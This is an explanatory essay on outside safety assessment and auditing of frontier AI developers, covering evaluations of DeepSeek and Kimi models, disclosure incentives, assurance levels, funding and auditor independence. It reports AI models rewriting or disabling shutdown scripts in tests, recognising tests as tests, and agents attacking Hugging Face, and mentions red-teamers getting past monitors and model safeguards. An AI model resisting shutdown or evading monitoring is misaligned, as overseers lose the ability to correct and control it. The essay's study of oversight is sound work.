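- At L1, the model is less capable in that area than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the usual tests.
- At L2, it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must do further analysis and get approval from its ethics committee.
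- At L3, it matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it has documented a sufficient safety margin.

These thresholds are relative, so they rise whenever a rival publishes the weights of a more capable model. DeepSeek could argue that its release adds little danger if people can already download a stronger model. But if every developer reasoned this way, the level that counts as routine would keep rising.

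The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and teams, and can invite outside experts when it thinks it needs them. DeepSeek also promises a model card with every general-purpose model, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026).

DeepSeek got its first major outside assessment a week before publishing the policy. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee that didn't depend on the results, and had no power to review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested.

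The findings on control were less reassuring. V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases, or 12% when it had extra guardrails. DeepSeek runs its guardrails on its own servers and doesn't supply them with the weights, so the higher figure is the relevant one for anyone who downloads the model. Concordia advised caution because the model often recognised the shutdown tests as tests.

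Concordia assessed the August version and published in late November, too late for DeepSeek to hold back the weights. Tencent, by contrast, had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*. Z.ai worked with Concordia in September, as Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports, so its answer to the institute's survey is now out of date.

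Moonshot told the BBC that it regards third-party contributions as essential to safer AI, but it was slow to respond to one. The security company Mindgard emailed Moonshot in July about a way to bypass the safeguards of two Kimi models, and wrote again a week later. Mindgard says in Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică* that Moonshot replied only after the BBC asked about the problem.

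Chinese law may partly explain why Chinese developers make fewer voluntary promises. They must already file their algorithms and carry out security assessments before release, so they may gain less from a public pledge than an American company would. But the institute found no binding national rule on testing for abilities such as helping to make weapons. China also had no close equivalent of AISI or CAISI in mid-2025. Its nearest counterpart mainly represented the country abroad and didn't appear set up to test frontier models, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

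### Assessment without consent

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't stop others from assessing the model. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone could download and run the model.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it closer to the older GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. A developer can't veto such a finding or ask for redactions.

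An uninvited assessor can still have its own interests. CAISI is part of the US government, DeepSeek's main rivals are American, and The Decoder suspects CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI reported that China was falling further behind, while an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. But public weights also let other people test the model themselves and challenge CAISI's result, which they can't do when an assessor has examined an unreleased model in private.

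In July, CAISI and AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Whether Moonshot, the model's developer, cooperated is unknown.

Assessors can also test a model through its public API without the developer's consent. Fangcun AI did this with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October, without funding or special access from the company. The Straits Times reported in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* that, after a warning of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown. A developer could close a tester's account, but it couldn't stop tests on weights that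 people have already downloaded.

Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open-weight models allow more outside scrutiny than closed ones. This is true of the model itself, but the weights don't show what happened in training, how staff use unreleased models or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. An assessor still needs the company's cooperation to learn those things.

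### Reasons to submit and to refuse

The simplest reason to accept assessment is that assessors find faults. CAISI helped OpenAI fix two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and METR found new ways to get past Anthropic's monitoring. A developer gets this benefit even if the findings stay private, which may be why some accept testing but resist publication.

Assessment can also benefit a developer by reassuring customers, investors and employees. A hospital that wants to use a model can't inspect the developer's safeguards, so it may prefer a supplier that outsiders have checked. Investors may worry about an accident that would ruin the company. Employees may want evidence that their employer keeps its promises, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed urged it to continue working with outsiders. Concordia's Cheng Yuan told the South China Morning Post that the independence of third parties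 is key to trust in the results.

Some developers may also hope that voluntary assessment will persuade lawmakers not to require anything stricter. Others may want a requirement, because they already pay for assessment and would like their rivals to pay too. Anthropic, for example, supported the Illinois audit law.

Developers with open weights have a further reason to accept assessment. Refusing to cooperate doesn't keep a model's faults secret, because outsiders will publish results about it anyway. By commissioning an assessment, a developer such as DeepSeek could at least choose a qualified assessor and have the latest version of its model tested.

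Developers' reasons to refuse assessment are often commercial. An assessor who learns how a company trains its models could reveal something valuable to a rival, even by accident. Testing can also delay a release. If a new model would bring in $50 million a week, waiting the 20 business days (four weeks) suggested in AEF-1 would delay $200 million in sales.

Fees are probably a smaller obstacle. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, although AISI, CAISI and METR have no financial ties to it. Google pays its testers for their time. Providing staff to prepare documents, answer questions and set up secure access may be a heavier burden, especially for a smaller company such as Mistral.

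Lawyers may advise against an assessment because a written report of a fault could help victims sue if the company fails to fix it. But legal worries don't always rule out assessment. Meta cited legal uncertainty when it refused to sign the EU Code, but it also gave METR, an outside assessor, access, so it seems to have objected to the Code's terms more than to outside assessors.

Some developers also distrust the assessors. A Chinese company has reason to be wary of an American government agency, and some American executives think the main nonprofits are too close to their competitors. Others may not take the danger seriously. The institute writes that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI, and developers who think the risks are small have little reason to pay for an assessment.

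### Should silence count as bad news?

Developers may refuse assessment for many reasons, so it's hard to know what a refusal means. Economists have a well-known argument that people should assume the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed it in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers.

To apply the argument to AI, suppose five developers have safety qualities of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Each knows its own quality, but the public knows only the five values, not which developer has which. A developer can submit to an assessment that reveals its exact quality or stay silent, but it can't lie. Each wants the public to think as well of it as possible.

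Suppose assessment is free. If all five stay silent, the public assumes that each has the average quality, 50. The developers at 75 and 100 are better than that, so they submit. The silent group is now 0, 25 and 50, with an average of 25, so the developer at 50 submits too. That leaves 0 and 25, with an average of 12.5, and the developer at 25 submits. Only the worst developer is still silent, and the public can work out that its quality is 0. The public now knows every developer's quality, although no law required anyone to submit.

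The result changes if assessment has a cost, such as delay or the loss of secrets. A developer now submits only if

q − c > average quality of the silent developers

where q is its own quality and c is the cost, measured in the same units. Let the cost be 30. When all five are silent, the developer at 100 gets 100 − 30 = 70 by submitting, which beats 50. The developer at 75 would get 45, so it waits. But once the best developer has left the group, the average falls to 37.5, and 45 is now the better choice. The remaining three have an average of 25. The developer at 50 would get only 20 by submitting, so it stays silent, and so do the two below it.

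Only the top two developers submit. The public can infer that a silent developer is worse than either of them, but can't tell a mediocre developer from a terrible one, so the developer at 50 looks worse than it is and the developer at 0 looks better. If the cost fell to 20, the developer at 50 would also submit, because it would net 30, which is more than the 25 it gets by staying silent.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

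The companies that admit the most assessors also have the highest scores on the institute's index. This fits the prediction, but it is partly because the experts who graded the companies gave credit for outside testing.

HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark, offers a fairer check because it doesn't depend on a company's cooperation. It scores models on refusing harmful requests and avoiding social bias, among other things. In the results that the institute collected in May, Alibaba's model had the highest average, 0.98 out of 1, just ahead of OpenAI's at 0.97. Mistral's had the lowest, 0.67. The institute found no outside pre-release testing at either Alibaba or Mistral, so the lack of such evidence did not reliably indicate a low score on this benchmark. The benchmark is narrow, though, and Alibaba could still do badly on dangerous abilities or internal safeguards.

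The argument fails partly because developers often don't know their own quality. Anthropic didn't know about the eleven-month gap in its filter, and OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A developer may stay silent because it has never looked for a fault. It may even prefer not to look, since a report would create a record it would have to act on.

The argument also assumes that an assessment reveals quality exactly, on a single scale. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. A good developer may therefore fear an unfairly bad result. Safety also has many parts, so a developer can invite outsiders to test only its strongest area. The public then sees that the developer accepted an assessment but may not notice which areas were not tested.

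The public also cannot always tell whether the developer or the assessor is responsible for a missing report. METR did not test GPT-5.5 before release, but OpenAI told the institute that METR had declined because it lacked capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. An outsider who knew only that there was no report might have blamed OpenAI. Outsiders could also miss a developer's withdrawal, since a company could have left METR's joint assessment without the public knowing that it had taken part.

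A company's silence is easier to interpret when every company receives the same request and outsiders can see which ones didn't answer, as with the institute's survey. xAI had answered earlier editions, so it can't easily claim that it didn't know about the survey or couldn't complete it. A busy company might still skip a survey for reasons unrelated to safety.

Costs also differ between developers, and may be highest for the safest. Suppose that, in the example, assessment costs 20 for most developers but 80 for the best one, because its secrets are unusually valuable. The best developer would get only 100 − 80 = 20 by submitting, so it stays silent. The developer at 75 submits, because it would get 55, more than the average of 50 it would get by staying silent. The other four have an average of 43.75, and the developer at 50 would get only 30 by submitting, so nobody else does. The silent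 group contains the best developer as well as the three worst, so the public would be wrong to assume that every silent developer is worse than the one that submitted.

Finally, a developer has to lose something by staying silent, or it has little reason to disclose bad news. In the example, it loses something whenever the public thinks less of it. But many real customers care more about price and performance, and a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never chose the model. The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models, in the week after its release in October. At the time, DeepSeek had an F from the institute, and Concordia had not yet published its assessment.

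## What would make an assessment credible

A developer that agrees to be assessed usually keeps some control over the result. It may pick the assessor, narrow the questions or hold back evidence. To judge how much this matters, a reader needs to know who chose the assessor, who paid, what the assessor saw, who controlled publication, what was in scope, and what had to happen after a bad finding. The last three rows of the table describe audits that companies have promised or that laws and bills would require.

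| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What the assessor sees | Who controls publication | Scope | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | METR's donors | The model, its chain of thought, some company data | OpenAI could block text based on private facts | One model | OpenAI decides |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | METR's donors | Unredacted reports, answers to questions | Anthropic could veto some reviews | Claims that Anthropic wrote | Anthropic revised some reports |
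| METR's joint assessment | METR and the four companies | METR's donors | Internal models, private answers | METR, minus private facts the companies removed | Rogue deployments | No duty to act |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Nearly what risk staff see | METR, with narrow redactions it can dispute | Risks, incidents and practices | METR can tell the public |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | METR's donors | Transcripts OpenAI supplied, nine researchers | OpenAI could redact | Seven questions | No duty to act |
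| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Varies | Selected models and records | Varies | A narrow subject each | Transluce also reports to a board committee |
| Concordia AI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | DeepSeek | The model's answers | Concordia AI | One released model | No duty to act |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | US government | Public weights | CAISI | One released model | No duty to act |
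| European Commission's own tests | Commission | Commission | The model and information it demands | Developer has no veto | Models with systemic risk | Possible fine or recall |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Not stated | Not stated | The developer's own controls | Board committee ensures repairs, with no deadline |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Enough to judge compliance | State gets the report, public a redacted copy | The developer's own framework | State can seek penalties for violations |
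| FRONTIER Act verification (bill) | Developer, from licensed verifiers | Developer | Unredacted records, staff, systems | Government gets the report, public a redacted copy | Whole company | Government can suspend work if a catastrophe is imminent |

CAISI and Concordia AI were free to publish what they liked about DeepSeek's model, but neither examined the company. METR saw far more when it studied how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it could publish only a heavily redacted report. METR says some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover.

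No row in the table shows an assessor whom the developer didn't choose examining the whole company, and none links a particular finding to a particular fix. No second assessor with the same access repeated any part of the completed assessments that used private information, so readers can't tell whether another competent team would have reached the same conclusion.

Developers have no duty to fix the problems assessors find, and this has already mattered. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, but METR could expect nothing more than a better report. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Anthropic wrote that threshold, judges whether it has crossed it and can change the policy.

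### The plan from Brundage and colleagues

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) is a detailed plan for closing these gaps. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI and co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank that wants every frontier developer to undergo outside audits. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but doesn't mean to become a regular auditor. Co-authors of the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if governments and companies followed the paper's advice.

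Brundage and colleagues propose eight principles:

- Audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft and tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI.
- Auditors should judge the company as a whole.
- Every report should state how much confidence it supports.
- Auditors should have deep access, under security strict enough to protect the company's secrets.
- Monitoring should continue after the report, which should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold.
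- Auditors should be expert and independent.
- They should follow a standard process but choose their own methods, and be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.
- Reports should set out the scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, with a full version for the board and sometimes for regulators.

Under the fifth principle, a conclusion would apply only to a named version of a model, with specified safety settings and a specified use. This would change current practice a great deal. For example, OpenAI built always-on agents on GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after releasing it. Under this rule, the pre-release findings might have lapsed until somebody checked the new product.

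Judging a whole company is difficult in practice. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the paper's co-authors, told NPR that moving from one model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation to the results. "It's a mess," she said. An auditor who widens the scope may therefore avoid a misleadingly narrow conclusion but reach a much less precise one.

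### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how sure the auditor can be, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and their forecasts in the last column date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
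| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, chain of thought, a few internal documents | No glaring faults, if the company's statements are true | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Partial view inside key systems, samples of logs, computing records, interviews | Practice matches policy in the areas sampled | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
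| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records, decisions and relevant staff | Very likely correct, barring sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Holds even if the company is determined to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Suppose a developer claims that it tests every large model before its staff may use it. At AAL-1, the auditor would examine one model and accept a signed statement about the others. At AAL-2, the auditor would choose several models, read their test logs, repeat some of the tests and ask staff in different departments whether people follow the rule. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch all large training runs as they happened and could notice a model that nobody had mentioned. At AAL-4, the auditor would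 also check the computing hardware for tampering, rather than trust the developer's records of those runs.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because it matches the best existing practice and assessors can already do it. They define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best, so the minimum would apply well beyond the three or four leading companies. For those leaders, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. AAL-2 covers more than one product and is the lowest level at which auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather directly instead of on the company's statements. They don't recommend AAL-3 yet because nobody knows how to do it at a reasonable cost without exposing the company's secrets.

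SecureBio had four business days with Astra, less than the few weeks usual for AAL-1. The METR team inside Anthropic has access that in some respects goes beyond AAL-2. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic restricts three kinds of information, while an AAL-3 auditor can examine any system or decision. AAL-3 also calls for several accredited auditors and an oversight body that can inspect their work, neither of which exists for frontier AI.

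### When the developer lies

The two lower levels can catch carelessness much more easily than deceit. Suppose a company has trained 200 models and failed to run a required test on four of them. An auditor who checks 20 models at random will miss all four about 65% of the time:

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.65

If the auditor checks 100 models, the chance of missing all four falls to about 6%. But if the company has left those four models off the list, the auditor could check every model on it and still find none of them.

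Brundage and colleagues consider this completeness problem very hard, perhaps impossible, to solve fully. An employee can switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and either act may leave little trace in the documents an auditor reads. Even financial auditors, who have had centuries of practice with simpler records, have historically been poor at detecting deliberate fraud.

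Auditors can partly guard against concealment by accounting for a company's computing power. If the company owns enough chips for 100 units of work a month and its records account for only 70, the auditor can ask how the other 30 were used. Auditors can also compare private documents with public ones and offer rewards to employees who reveal hidden training runs, though rewards will achieve little if staff are afraid to speak to outsiders. These methods make a lie harder to sustain because more people have to take part and more records have to agree.

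How much of this is necessary depends on who relies on the result. A hospital choosing a supplier may reasonably assume that the company isn't running a conspiracy, so AAL-2 would be a large improvement for it. Two rival governments that had agreed to limit AI development would not assume this. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for that case, and the international agreement Amodei wants would probably require it.

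### One job or two

Shlegeris objects to *Frontier AI Auditing* on the grounds that producing facts and weighing evidence are different jobs. Part of his reasoning is that an analyst of the overall risk will usually work several steps away from the person who established any particular fact. He therefore sees no particular benefit in having the people who try to break into a company's network work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment.

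Testing a developer's safeguards can be separate work from judging its overall risk. In a project from October, for example, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and, according to METR, found a number of new vulnerabilities. They didn't need a view on how dangerous OpenAI was overall, and an analyst could later use their results without knowing how to carry out the attacks.

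The analyst and the specialist still have to work together when checking the company's facts. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests. The analyst has to choose which ones, because the analyst knows which the argument depends on, but a specialist can run them. Brundage and colleagues' design allows this through subcontracting, although they acknowledge that it can become unclear who is responsible when several organisations share an audit.

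### Insurance and protection from lawsuits

A developer needs a reason to buy an expensive audit that may embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues place some hope in insurers, who lose money when they underestimate a risk and so want audits to be accurate. Suppose an insurer thinks an unaudited developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million claim. The insurer must charge at least $10 million a year to cover the expected loss. If a good audit lowers that estimate to 1%, the insurer can charge $5 million, which saves the developer more than the $1 million the audit cost.

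The evidence that insurers help to reduce risks comes from other industries. The market for AI insurance is still unsettled. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI, others sell special cover for it, and many existing policies are unclear about it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, so that businesses know which losses they would bear themselves and have a reason to prefer audited models.

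Insurance does much less about the worst risks. If the policy in the example pays at most $500 million, a $1 trillion catastrophe adds no more to the premium than an equally likely $500 million accident. Brundage and colleagues concede that insurance suits the everyday failures of AI products better than the deeply uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that also helps fund AVERI.

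A law could also protect audited developers from lawsuits. The first draft of California's SB 813 could have done this, but the final statute lacks the protection, so it won't provide evidence of how the idea works in practice. A developer that expects to pay $50 million a year for harm its models cause would buy a $1 million audit to avoid most of that liability, but would then have less reason to prevent the harm. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse the idea and warn that broad protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for protection is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that the best precautions couldn't have stopped.

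Brundage and colleagues are more favourable to protecting auditors from lawsuits. A developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price, and a small nonprofit auditor could go bankrupt defending itself. Auditors who fear this may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. To avoid leaving victims with nobody to sue, Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to auditors who follow established good practice.

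### Buyers and investors

Governments can refuse to buy AI from a developer that hasn't had an audit. They could specify the assurance level, the risks to cover and the auditor's qualifications, with the strictest terms for health and defence. This would create demand for audits before any general law required them. Brundage and colleagues argue for the idea but have no measurements of its effect on AI developers.

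A purchasing rule that requires an assessment affects only companies that want the contracts. The paper gives Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example of a developer that may not prioritize releasing anything. A purchasing department is also likely to ask only about the product it is buying, so it could miss a more dangerous model that the developer uses internally. An army that badly wants the newest model may also waive its rule.

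Investors could make similar demands. AVERI wants them to examine safety and security before they invest, and a securities regulator could require safety audits from listed companies, much as regulators already require audited accounts. The evidence is weakest for investors, whom Brundage and colleagues mention only in passing. Investors' interests also differ from the public's. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so the owners of a $500 billion company would lose at most $500 billion whether a catastrophe cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion. A delayed release, however, costs them money immediately. Investors may therefore demand good evidence about accidents that could ruin the company but care too little about how much damage those accidents would do to everyone else.

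### Licences and penalties

The strongest incentive for a developer to accept an audit would be needing one to get a licence to release a model, because refusing would mean losing all the revenue from that model. In European aviation, a company whose organisation or activities change so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its approval, which gives it a reason to keep its practices in order between inspections. But AI developers change their products far more often, and with few qualified auditors, a queue could form quickly. Brundage himself thinks that requiring government approval before release will rarely, if ever, be right for AI.

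Licensing the auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would, is a milder step, but Gujarat's certificates did little while nobody checked the auditors' readings.

In the United States, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after accounting scandals such as Enron's. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could set standards, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. For a penalty to deter a lenient auditor who cares only about money,

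chance of detection × penalty > gain from leniency

An oversight body that regularly repeats audits can deter leniency with much smaller fines than one that waits for disasters. Suppose leniency would earn an auditor an extra $1 million. If only a catastrophe would expose the bad audit, and the chance of one is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $100 million, which few auditors could pay. If a second auditor repeats one audit in five and always recognises leniency, a penalty of just over $5 million is enough.

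The evidence for this approach is better than for most of the others, although none of it comes from AI. Random repeat checks were part of the package that cut false reports in Gujarat, and researchers have found better results in financial auditing where lead auditors must sign their findings. The approach is weakest in assuming that a second auditor can recognise leniency, because honest AI assessors may disagree with each other. A regulator could more safely punish an auditor who recorded an interview that never took place or reported a test that nobody ran.

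### Who can pay for assessments

AI assessors have mostly relied on donations and payments from developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

If developers pay for their own assessments, funding grows with the amount of work, and the companies that create the risk bear the cost. But the auditor then has a reason to please the client, as in Gujarat. Financial auditing rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds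 of work.

Assessors funded by donations don't need to charge developers a fee. METR recently received $71 million in commitments. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced an earlier award to METR of about $17 million. At $1 million each, the $71 million would pay for about 70 audits at AAL-2 if METR spent it on nothing else. METR refuses donations even from employees of frontier developers. AVERI accepts money from some current and former employees, but not from executives, and no donor provides most of its funding.

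Donors can still shape the field by funding work on the risks that worry them most, and they can stop giving. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement, apart from its free use of developers' models. The operational requirement is harder to meet, because METR could hardly study Anthropic's unreleased models without Anthropic's help.

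A levy would make every developer pay for audits while someone else chose the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment. If five developers each had annual revenue of $10 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $50 million a year, enough for several AAL-2 audits of each developer. A levy would need a law or an agreement among competitors. If the developers' own industry body ran the fund, the auditors would still have to please the industry.

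Assessors funded by a government do not need money from developers. The UK's AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, while CAISI has far less. A new government can cut such a budget or change what the institute studies. Some public money also goes to private assessors. AISI is among METR's funders, and the EU's AI Office pays METR for technical advice. Such funding can diversify a nonprofit's income, but an assessor that relied on it heavily would depend on a government instead of on developers.

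For the few companies at the frontier, a levy controlled by an independent public body looks like the best of these options for funding routine audits, because the income is steady and no developer can threaten to withdraw it. Donors would still be useful for funding new methods and work on questions that neither governments nor companies want to ask.

### Too few assessors, with too many ties

More funding does not quickly lead to more assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had between 15 and 20. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, later said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If METR placed six people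 in each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, it would need 36 people, which could have been its entire staff in January.

Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as part-time auditors and pairing specialist groups with large professional firms. They also warn against creating demand for audits faster than the supply of good auditors can grow, because overworked auditors facing a legal deadline will cut corners.

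In such a small field, assessors often know the people they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing the personal ties METR has disclosed and its offices in Constellation, a research centre it shares with some AI company staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. By that standard, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

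Gyges is right that accountants face stricter rules. METR discloses these ties, but readers can't tell from a general disclosure whether the person who wrote a particular finding had one. METR's conclusion that Anthropic had understated how fast AI was accelerating its research is some evidence against favouritism, but it isn't conclusive, because readers don't see the findings an assessor chose not to pursue.

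Where a long ban on audits by former employees would be too restrictive, Brundage and colleagues propose letting them do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who has no stake in the company. This compromise seems workable, provided the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it. Brundage and colleagues also want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial interests.

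Gyges also complains that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Replacing METR's staff with strangers wouldn't change that. Shlegeris says Redwood is mostly free of this pressure from developers because it depends little on official relationships with them and could survive losing those relationships. An assessor whose main purpose is to work with developers can't easily make that claim.

### Whether to mark down a developer that withholds information

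The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman rated developers' safety efforts for AI Lab Watch. He at first gave Google a poor rating for security because the company disclosed little about its security. Shlegeris reports that some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible or less useful.

Suppose an assessor scores security from 0 to 100 and would guess 60 for a developer it knows nothing about. If the assessor publishes that guess, a developer whose true score is 40 gains 20 points by staying silent. If the assessor instead gives every silent developer a 10, the same developer gains 30 points by disclosing its security practices. But a developer whose true score is 90 and who keeps its defences secret for good reasons also gets a 10. Its employees know the score is wrong, and its managers can tell them that the assessor is uninformed.

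When a developer withholds information, assuming the worst gives developers a better incentive, while guessing gives a better estimate of the risk. Shlegeris thinks assessors should plausibly try to win support for assuming the worst, though he expects this to be hard. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion only when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. They cite accounting standards as a precedent, but under those standards an accountant who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, which is milder than presuming the accounts are false.

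An assessor could also publish separate results for security and disclosure, such as "security probably between 40 and 80" and "disclosure poor". This would be accurate, and a government buyer or an insurer could still refuse to deal with any company whose disclosure was poor. The disclosure result would have little effect if nobody acted on it.

The fairest rule probably depends on what the developer refused. A company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences, because attackers would read them. It has much less reason to refuse a confidential inspection by a qualified assessor who would publish only the conclusions. AI Lab Watch worked from public information, so its low rating penalised Google for secrecy that is partly justified. The same rating would have been much easier to defend if Google had refused a secure private inspection.
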